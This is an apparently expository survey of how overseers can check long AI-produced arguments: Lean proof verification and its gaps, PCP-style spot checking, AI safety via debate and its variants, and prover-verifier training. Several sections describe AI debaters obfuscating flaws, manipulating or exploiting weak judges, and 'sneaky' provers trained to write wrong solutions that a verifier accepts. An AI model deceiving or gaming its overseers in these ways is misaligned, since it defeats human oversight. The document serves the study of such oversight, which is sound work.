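theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
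  intro h            -- assume "p and q", and call it h
  apply And.intro    -- prove q and p separately
  · exact h.right    -- q is the right half of h
  · exact h.left     -- p is the left half of h
```

Kris Yotam's wiki's *Lean (proof assistant)* also gives a version in which one command replaces all four steps:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  grind
```

The command `grind` searches for a proof automatically. The kernel still checks the full proof that `grind` constructs, so a false theorem would fail, but the human reader doesn't see the steps. Anyone can supply them here, but in harder theorems `grind` may run a search that nobody could reconstruct by hand.

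### What people still have to check

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code. It cannot tell whether that is the statement the author meant. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would notice this mistake as soon as they tried to prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, since the proof then succeeds. Rute (2025), writing on the Lean community's chat forum, mentions proofs that put inconsistent variables before the theorem, which makes it possible to prove anything.

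The code may also prove a different theorem from the one in the paper. Of 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Xena Project counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result. *The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, describes a similar audit of the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of them, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

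Definitions can take far longer to read than the statement that uses them. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Some 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

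Xena Project estimates that to understand what those lines prove, a person must read about 5,600 lines of definitions, or one for every 7,700 lines of proof. In November the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The post argues that by far the strongest evidence for the definitions is that the theorem could be proved. If a wrong definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would have been false. But if the theorem only says that every finite simple group is on the list, a definition that lets in an extra group would not stop the proof.

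The machine check also found errors that human readers had missed. Axiom reports 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that needed resolving, along with many smaller errors such as misprints and missing hypotheses. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which they avoid by proving the theorem another way.

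An auditor must also run the check and see which axioms the proof uses. Running the check can be hard when the code is very long. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the Xena Project post describes running out of memory and then borrowing a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Rute thinks that an added axiom can be reasonable when it stands for an earlier result that is too hard to formalize, but that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

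A tool called comparator can do part of this work. A person writes the intended statement in a trusted file. According to Lean's reference manual, the tool then builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it in the kernel and checks that it proves that statement. The example settings on Reservoir, Lean's package index, permit only three standard axioms.

### Who checks the checker

In July 2026, a kernel bug let Lean accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of numbers. An independent checker, nanoda, accepted it too. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) attributes this to a separate bug in an outdated version of nanoda. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of the report.

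Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, used the episode to question whether proof assistants should store complete proofs. Some systems don't need to, because they let only a small, protected part of the program create theorems. Paulson compares a stored proof to a spare car on a trailer, and knew of no independent checker that had caught an error the kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI-assisted search had found more kernel mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. This only partly answers Paulson, because the mistakes came from a deliberate bug hunt and not from a proof that anyone had relied on.

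Lean's developers have also started to verify the checkers themselves. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) presents con-leche, a kernel with a formal proof of consistency that Claude wrote under close human supervision. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and it doesn't rule out bugs in the compiler that turns the kernel's code into a program. A second version in another programming language guards against such bugs. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), con-leche's creator recalls that people used the kernel in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

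De Moura warns that the current method of rechecking with external kernels does not scale to the largest projects. One already has more than 50 million lines, and some proposed libraries would exceed a billion.

None of these checks shows that an accompanying proof in ordinary language is correct, because an AI translating that proof into Lean may quietly replace a faulty step with a valid one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not match the company's written proof. The theorem can still be true, but an overseer who reads the written proof should not assume that the Lean check covers it.

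### Making accepted proofs shorter

AI provers that earn rewards only for correct proofs tend to write very long ones. Seed-Prover's Lean proof of one problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad has 4,357 lines and 16 times as many characters as the informal proof. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to shorten such proofs. Lean rejects any shortened proof that is no longer correct, so the model can learn without human examples.

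The researchers collected 145,000 machine-written proofs and trained the model in two ways. In expert iteration, the model writes four shorter versions of each proof, Lean discards the invalid ones, and the model trains on the shortest one left if it is at least 20% shorter than the original. The next round starts from the shortened proofs. In reinforcement learning, the reward is the fraction of the proof's length that the model removes, or zero if the new proof fails.

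To shorten a test proof, the researchers sampled many versions, kept the valid one with the fewest tokens of Lean code, and repeated the process. They used 64 samples in each of six rounds and 1,024 in each of two more.

| Proofs | Number | Mean length before | Mean length after | Mean reduction per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (mostly school competition problems) | 194 | 334 | 75 | 87.9% |
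| PutnamBench (university competition problems) | 75 | 1,468 | 811 | 57.2% |

On miniF2F, total length fell by 78%, less than the mean reduction per proof, because the longest proofs shrank by the smallest percentage. For four IMO proofs by Seed-Prover, the mean reduction was 49%. Just deleting commands that had no effect, which doesn't require a language model, cut mean length by about 10% on miniF2F and 7% on PutnamBench.

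Gu and colleagues found that shortened proofs often ran faster, with 28% checking at least 1.5 times as fast as before, but some became slower. A single automated command takes one line of code and may start a long search, so token count is only a rough guide to how much work the computer or the reader must do. The researchers want proofs that people can understand, but their reward is based on token count.

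*ImProver* (Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues, ICLR 2025) uses GPT-4o to rewrite Lean proofs, and treats length and readability as separate targets. It measures length by the number of commands, and readability by the share of commands that explicitly state an intermediate result, which Lean users write with `have`.

| Target | Mean improvement, GPT-4o alone | Mean improvement, ImProver | Theorems that ImProver improved |
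|---|---|---|---|
| Length (percentage cut) | 3.7 | 21.0 | 35% |
| Readability (gain in percentage points) | 2.2 | 9.3 | 25% |

The two targets can conflict. In one of the paper's examples, ImProver cuts a human-written lemma from 12 commands to 6. The original states that x = w and proves it before using it, so an auditor can check that small claim separately. The short version packs the reason into a single substitution without stating the claim, and a reader first has to work out what the claim is.

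Ahuja and colleagues also tested a combined score, which subtracts one point for each command and adds five for each explicit intermediate result. The longer version of this lemma scores higher. But a model can raise the readability measure by stating results that the proof never uses. The researchers tried to prevent this by showing the model many human-written examples instead of training it only to maximize the score.

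Lean code also doesn't show what remains to be proved after each command. ImProver extracts this information from Lean and inserts it as comments for the language model. In one example, this turns a three-line proof into more than twenty lines without changing the reasoning.

### Shorter proofs with weaker conclusions

A shortened Lean proof must still establish the same theorem, but a proof about a neural network's performance can also become shorter by guaranteeing less. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues studied this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of several numbers, and looked for proofs that a model's accuracy was at least some value.

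Four numbers with 64 possible values each make about 16.8 million inputs. The brute-force proof runs the model on all of them and gives its exact accuracy. Each extra number multiplies the work by 64, so the method quickly becomes impractical.

The shorter proofs use an explanation of how the model works. The model gives most weight to the largest number and copies that number to the output. A proof can therefore bound how much weight the smaller numbers could get in the worst case, and how reliably the model copies, without trying every combination of numbers. The researchers devised 102 proof strategies and tested them on models from 151 training runs. They measured a proof's length by the computation needed to check it.

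Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds, guaranteeing accuracy further below what the model actually achieved. Explanations that matched the model's internal workings more closely gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the error left over when a proof replaces parts of the network with simpler approximations. The proof has to assume that each error does as much harm as possible, and these worst cases add up even if they could never occur together.

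Later in 2024, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the method in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* to networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran about three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They got no useful guarantee from earlier explanations of the same kind of network. An overseer can therefore use a compact proof to test an explanation, though a weak guarantee may also mean that the proof handled the leftover error badly.

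### Whether a checked proof must also be readable

The case for accepting unreadable proofs is strongest when nobody knows whether the result is true. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) give the Navier–Stokes result as an example in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*. They find its written proof mostly incomprehensible but say the Lean check leaves little doubt about the result. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can check every result personally, and presents Lean as a remedy.

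The same argument applies to software. In Philipp's project, AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and people reviewed only the specifications, which define what each program must do. A wrong specification could still pass every check. In tests with planted defects, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforced the rest of the process failed in six places, which he then fixed.

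Avigad and colleagues want to formalize nearly all of mathematics, but they think that correctness alone is often of little value. They expect the 13 million lines of code that confirm Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value, because nobody seriously doubted the theorem. Mathematicians also want to generalize proofs, connect them to other fields and reuse their parts, which requires understanding the code. The group warns that a bad formalization of existing results is worse than none, because it could discourage better work.

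This objection is weaker when an overseer only has to accept or reject a result. The overseer can then let the computer check a proof of any length it can handle, and spend the available time on the statement and definitions. Readability matters when someone has to change the proof later, or when the formal statement cannot capture everything the overseer cares about.

A proof can also become readable after the machine has checked it. According to slides from Lean (2026), the mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs. A team led by Johan Commelin used Lean as a guide to verify and simplify the proof without fully understanding it. AI-written code may be easier to rewrite than to clean up. After a company used AI to formalize Maryna Viazovska's sphere-packing results, the team already working on the project tried to clean up the code. Avigad and colleagues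 report that the team found it better to discard it and write its own, still with plenty of help from AI.

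## Debate: checking a long argument by reading a small part of it

A proof assistant checks every line of a proof, but the proof must be written in a formal language. An overseer who doesn't have time to read all of a contract, a research plan or a proof in ordinary prose has to choose which parts to read. In the 1990s, theorists proved that reading a tiny random sample of a proof can be enough to check it, if the prover first makes the proof longer.

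### The PCP theorem

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem applies to every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A prover can rewrite any such solution as a longer text, still of polynomial length, that a verifier can test by reading a few randomly chosen bits. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the number as three. One test may miss a false proof, so the verifier repeats it at new random places. If each test had a 50% chance of missing a false proof, seven independent tests would all miss it less than 1% of the time.

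For this to work, the new text has to spread every part of the solution over its whole length. One simple encoding is enough to prove a weaker version of the theorem. For every group of positions in the solution, it records 1 if an odd number of those positions hold a 1, and 0 otherwise:

| Group of positions | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1,2 | 1,3 | 2,3 | 1,2,3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding of 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
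| Encoding of 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two solutions differ in one bit out of three, but their encodings differ in four out of eight. Changing one bit of a solution of any length changes half the bits of its encoding, so a randomly chosen bit of the encoding has a 50% chance of being one that changed.

A dishonest prover could also write down a row that encodes no solution at all. To catch this, the verifier picks two groups at random, such as {1,2} and {2,3}. It reads their entries and the entry for {1,3}, the group of positions that belong to only one of the two. In a genuine encoding, these three entries always add up to an even number. Similar tests check that the encoded solution is correct. This encoding is far too long for practical use, since a 100-bit solution would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries. The full theorem uses much shorter but more complicated encodings.

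Ordinary prose does not spread errors in this way. A wrong step in a 100-step argument changes only one line, so a few random checks will probably miss it. An AI cannot simply re-encode the prose, because the encoding turns the rules for a correct solution into arithmetic, and someone has to state those rules exactly. But whether a study has a serious flaw is a matter of human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat such judgement as a black box, something that answers questions but whose workings no one can inspect, and they point out that the PCP theorem is false for computations that use one.

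In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain the intuition behind a related impossibility result. If a conclusion depends on every one of a long list of judgements, one wrong judgement can overturn it, so the overseer has to check them all. Their own protocols work when the conclusion would survive a few errors. If, for example, it changes only when more than 5% of the judgements are wrong, a prover supporting a false conclusion must falsify more than 5% of them. Then 59 random checks will find at least one false judgement over 95% of the time, whether the list has a thousand judgements or a million. The overseer also needs to know that the prover asked the right questions, and most of the paper's technical work deals with this. To make an argument tolerate this many errors, the researchers suggest rephrasing each question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer.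 This makes the argument longer, but a small sample then reveals more about it.

### Recursive debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second AI to find the part of an argument worth reading. Two models, usually called Alice and Bob, argue before the overseer, who acts as judge. In the recursive form, Alice makes a claim and splits it into smaller ones. Bob disputes one of these, Alice splits that one, and they continue until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to settle. The model that is right about that claim wins the debate.

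One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are six primes from 0 to 15 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice says there are seven:

| Round | Alice's claim | How she splits it | Bob attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 primes from 0 to 15 | 4 from 0 to 7, 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 2 | 3 primes from 8 to 15 | 1 from 8 to 11, 2 from 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 3 | 2 primes from 12 to 15 | 1 from 12 to 13, 1 from 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
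| 4 | 1 prime from 14 to 15 | 14 is not prime, 15 is prime | 15 |

The judge checks the addition in each row and then a single number. Since 15 is 3 × 5, Alice loses. A debate over a billion numbers would take about 30 rounds. If Alice's first count is correct, she can answer truthfully every time, which leaves Bob no false claim to attack.

The same method could work on software. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one AI writes a pull request (a proposed change to a program's code) and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function on that input, step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, saying that a library function doesn't behave as the coder claims. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer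 answers that the production system runs a different version. The judge only has to look up which version the production system runs, and never reads the rest of the change.

Irving and colleagues argue that most long arguments are long because they branch into many smaller ones, while a debate follows a single branch. Debaters can also split a chain of reasoning that has no branches. One debater states what she has established by the halfway point, and the other chooses which half to dispute. Ten rounds reduce about 1,000 steps to one. The researchers prove that, with perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponential time.

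The judge still has to understand the last claim. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, and Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge doesn't know what most of the words mean, so the debaters have to continue until they disagree about a single logical inference. The researchers also worry that judges may favour conclusions they already believe.

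### Flaws that neither debater can find

In theory, Bob always attacks the half of the range that contains the error, because the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. A real debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is.

In arithmetic, for example, a calculation can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If p is a prime greater than 2, dividing 2^(p−1) by p always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime. Its factors, 7 and 13, are easy to find by trial and error, but that search can be hopeless for a number with hundreds of digits.

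In 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, used this difference to illustrate what they call the obfuscated arguments problem. The question is whether RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, has smaller prime factors. The honest debater shows with a primality test that it does. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

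Both debaters know that at least one claim is false, but the honest one cannot tell which to attack. If it always could, it could find a factor by repeated halving, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for factoring. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the proof of the primality test must contain a mistake that is hard to find. Every step that the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

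Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that a flaw in a primality proof is much easier to find than a factor. They were more worried by debates between people on physics questions. For every question they had been studying, they could construct a dishonest argument that they could not distinguish from an honest one. Their method is to choose a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argue that it supports the answer, and repeat. After enough repetitions, a wrong answer rests on several false subclaims, and neither side knows which ones are false.

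The honest arguments were also long. Two published examples each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side. Small doubts matter in an argument that long. If 30 independent claims must all hold, the conclusion is 74% likely when each claim is 99% likely, but only 29% likely when each is 96% likely.

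Barnes and Christiano conclude that an overseer can trust an argument only if random checking would expose its flaws. The argument must be either small enough that a search would find a single flaw or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many. They believe many important decisions have no such argument. An expert may have a compact reason for a belief, built on concepts learned from long experience. To explain it to a layperson, the expert has to replace those concepts with many small steps, and may be unable to find a mistake in the long version. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) adds that some truths may have no convincing step-by-step argument, and suggests that plans for AI research may be hard to defend step by step.

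### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid obfuscation by giving up recursion. In their doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob names one step, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can test every step himself by predicting how a person would judge it, so Alice cannot hide a flaw from him. The honest debater needs little more computation than carrying out the full argument takes, and the judge needs the same small number of human judgements for a ten-page contract as for a thousand-page one.

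The method also allows for questions on which people disagree. In the researchers' example, an AI reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and must leave out any with a clear methodological flaw. For each study, Alice estimates how likely a person is to find such a flaw. If she says 75% and Bob objects, the judge asks several raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of ratings needed grows with the square of K, which measures how strongly small errors in the estimates can affect the result. K can be as large as T in an argument of T steps, but the method saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T.

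Someone still has to produce the full text. In the pull-request example, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impossible. Suppose an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps that only another AI could judge, and each takes 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full argument has a million steps. With one level of recursion, Alice would write the original 1,000 steps and then explain only the one that Bob disputes, for a total of 2,000. But if one of the original steps is wrong and neither debater can tell which, Alice would have to explain them all, which brings the total back to about a million.

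### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion but doesn't require Bob to locate the flaw. Each round has three steps:

1. Alice, the prover, splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims being true, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

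The judge settles the remaining claim in the last round. Along the way, Alice earns rewards for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors and loses them for predicting wrongly. The possible reward grows each round, so an honest Alice who finally exposes a false estimate gains more than she lost earlier.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be it. He then gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true but the main claim a 0% chance. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so she would have to pick a subclaim where 90% is badly wrong. Nine times out of ten, the one she picks will be true, and Bob's estimate will be only ten percentage points too low. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks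 to about one point, and she gains almost nothing.

The guarantees depend on how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being answered wrongly, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. This must hold for every ε, even if the errors occur in the most damaging combination. The value of ρ differs greatly between arguments:

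| Argument | ρ | Highest chance of a wrong conclusion if each subclaim has a 1% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| Proof with 20 steps that must all hold | 20 | 20% |
| Majority of 99 studies, 50 in favour | 50 | 50% |
| Majority of 99 studies, 66 in favour | about 4 | about 4% |
| Majority of 99 studies, all in favour | about 2 | about 2% |

A longer argument can therefore be more stable than a shorter one. Cutting the 66 favourable studies to the 50 needed for a majority would shorten the argument but raise ρ from about 4 to 50. Removing repeated text does not raise ρ, because a second copy of the same reasoning adds no independent support.

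The main theorem of the 2026 paper has two parts, for a debate with d levels:

- Completeness: Alice must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and her splits must be ρ-stable, each on at least a share 1 − γ of questions. She then has a strategy with an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on at least 1 − 2γ of questions, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: for any strategy of Alice's, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average payoff to the share of questions she answers correctly, divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η. This holds even if her splits are unstable and nobody can answer the subclaims.

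An Alice who answers 60% of questions correctly can thus earn only about 60% of the reward an honest Alice is guaranteed, so training should push her towards honesty. Soundness holds only on average over many questions. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to build him, because the construction in the proof uses the correct answers at every step. Bob's computation also grows with 2^(3q) for q subclaims, a factor of 64 for two subclaims but over a billion for ten, so each claim has to be split into only a few subclaims at a time.

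### Correct arguments that lose

If every split Alice can find is unstable, she loses even when her claim is true and she could answer every subclaim. The protocol cannot distinguish these arguments from false ones of the same kind, so it rejects both. One stable split is enough to avoid this. In the software example, Alice has to supply enough tests that her code is probably right even if Bob doubts any one test. If the code fails in a way that neither can identify, Bob gives low probabilities and Alice cannot show that any of them is unreasonable.

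Debate works worst for mathematical proofs, because a single wrong step can ruin them. Halving a proof of 1,024 steps down to single steps takes ten levels, with ρ = 2 at each. A useful training signal needs on the order of ρ^d debates for d levels, here 2¹⁰ or 1,024, so debate saves nothing over checking each step. If each claim is instead decided by a majority of eight independent pieces of evidence, all in favour, ρ is also 2. Ten levels then contain about a billion pieces of evidence, but the number of debates needed is still on the order of 1,024. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

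An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors found and fixed. That version defined stability by changes in conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true on its own. In the case of ten subclaims, each has only a 10% chance of being the false one, but if the first nine turn out to be true, the tenth is certainly false. Bob can therefore overturn the conclusion every time while changing the marginal probabilities only slightly. The corrected definition counts this as instability, which makes it harder for an argument to qualify as stable.

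Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, present a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. After Alice splits a claim, Bob can either win by showing that the split is too sensitive to errors, or pick a subclaim at random with probabilities calculated from the split. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a majority of papers support her, and counts two thirds of the papers in her favour. At least a sixth of all the papers must then be miscounted, so a random paper from her two thirds exposes a lie at least a quarter of the time. If she counts only 50 out of 99, a single miscounted paper could make her claim false, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so he objects that the split is too sensitive.

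With ρ = 4 and three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in a single debate, and about 300 debates raise that chance to 99%. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one applies to each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it learns about human judgement only by asking questions. To audit a sensitive argument by sampling, an overseer would need to know more about how the judgements are related.

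### What happens with real judges

Few experiments have tested debate on arguments that are too long for the judge to read. The questions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) were hard because of their specialist content and did not need many steps of reasoning. Some of the AI judges were also close in ability to the debater, which may partly explain why they benefited less than people did. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether deliberate rhetorical tactics give one side an advantage on questions with known answers. It points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

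Training can make this problem worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training a model through debates in front of a weaker AI judge. Learning to convince the judge of the true solution was considerably harder for the critic than learning to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots. The researchers think debaters will learn to manipulate the judge under current models and rules unless something restricts them.

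*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a longer exchange helps. A strong model solved a problem and defended its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The study compared this with consultancy, which has no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see the whole problem and solution. The score below is the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying correct solutions and one for identifying wrong ones. An F1 score combines the share of those solutions the judge found with precision, the share of its identifications that were right.

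| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairings that improved, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Those judges also checked the solution much less after reading the critic's opinion, which they treated as testimony to summarise. Extra text can therefore lead a judge to audit less.

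Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first response, so the judge could have read a much shorter transcript. But one counterexample can settle whether a program works, and the debaters never had to narrow a long argument down over several rounds. The result therefore leaves open whether recursion helps when a single criticism cannot settle the question.

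Earlier experiments limited what the judge could read, using questions about short stories that only the debaters had read in full. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares two that reached opposite conclusions. Parrish and colleagues gave judges a short time to read the story and found that debate did not make them more accurate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story, and debate helped. They suggested three reasons for the difference: their judges could keep the debate going until they were ready to decide, could ask the debaters questions, and knew much less than the debaters. Because these conditions changed together, the comparison does not isolate the effect of longer debates.

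Debate's measured benefit also depends on what it is compared with. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that, in experiments, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. But Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that when an AI judge has the same information as the debaters, debate does not significantly outperform asking the judge directly. It also reports that training the debaters produced a gain of about 4% in one study of short stories.

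The original 2018 experiment had the tightest reading limit. Irving and colleagues trained a neural network, the judge, to recognise handwritten digits from four or six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 48.2% of the time with four and 59.4% with six. Then two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge's accuracy rose to 85.2% with four pixels and 88.9% with six. In these debates, the liar had to name the false digit at the start. When any mistake by the judge instead counted as a win for the liar, accuracy was only 59.7% and 74.4%, because the honest debater had to rule out every other digit with the same few pixels. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not invent them, whereas a debater who argues in words can also make false statements.

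## Training models to write solutions that a weaker checker can verify

Debate needs an opponent who can show the judge the weak point in a long argument. A developer can instead train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow in full without an opponent's help.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 by adapting a game that Cem Anil and others proposed in 2021. Their baseline was the model whose solutions became long and unintelligible when it was rewarded only for correct answers.

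In the game, a large language model plays the prover in two roles. The helpful prover should write a correct solution that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover a wrong solution that the verifier accepts. The verifier is a much smaller model that reads one solution and scores how likely it is to be correct. Each round of training has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the initial prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with as many wrong solutions as correct ones.
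2. The verifier stays fixed while reinforcement learning trains the prover in both roles.

Both models then start the next round from their initial state, but the verifier now also trains on the latest solutions. These include any tricks that fooled it, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones.

For a problem x, let h be the helpful solution and s the sneaky one. Let v be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, and let c be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The prover maximizes the average over all problems of

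½ r(v(x, h), c(x, h)) + ½ r(v(x, s), 1 − c(x, s))

The reward function r must always give a solution that fits its role a higher reward than one that doesn't. Among solutions that fit, it must give higher rewards to those with higher verifier scores.

The version that worked best in practice departs from the first condition. The prover writes several solutions to each problem, and the reward depends on how far each one's score lies above the average for the group. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with an average score of 2 (in practice, scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1):

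| Verifier's score | Difference from average | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +3 | +3 | −3 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −3 | −1 | −1 |

For the sneaky prover, the last two columns swap. The helpful prover gets no more reward for a correct solution that the verifier doubts than for a wrong one, so it must learn to write solutions that the verifier can recognise as correct.

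Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that puts correctness first, with a fixed penalty for any solution that does not fit its role, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of the errors. Under the better reward, a very small classifier could tell the two provers apart almost perfectly at the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last.

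### What the game guarantees in theory

In the theory, the verifier moves first by committing to a way of scoring solutions, and the provers respond with whatever earns them the most reward. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy, exists exactly when completeness and soundness hold.

Soundness holds because, in equilibrium, the verifier gives no wrong solution a score above 0. If it did, the sneaky prover would earn more by switching to that solution, and the verifier would then be making an avoidable error. Similarly, if the helpful prover gave a wrong answer to some problem, it could earn more by giving a correct one.

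The proof assumes that a prover can produce any solution, which real language models cannot do, and training may never reach an equilibrium. The guarantee also covers only final answers. Because c does not depend on the steps, a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step counts as correct.

### Longer solutions on grade-school problems

The provers and verifiers came from the GPT-4 family. In the main human study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements. They worked within the 45-second limit, without a calculator or scratch paper, and were instructed to guess if they ran out of time.

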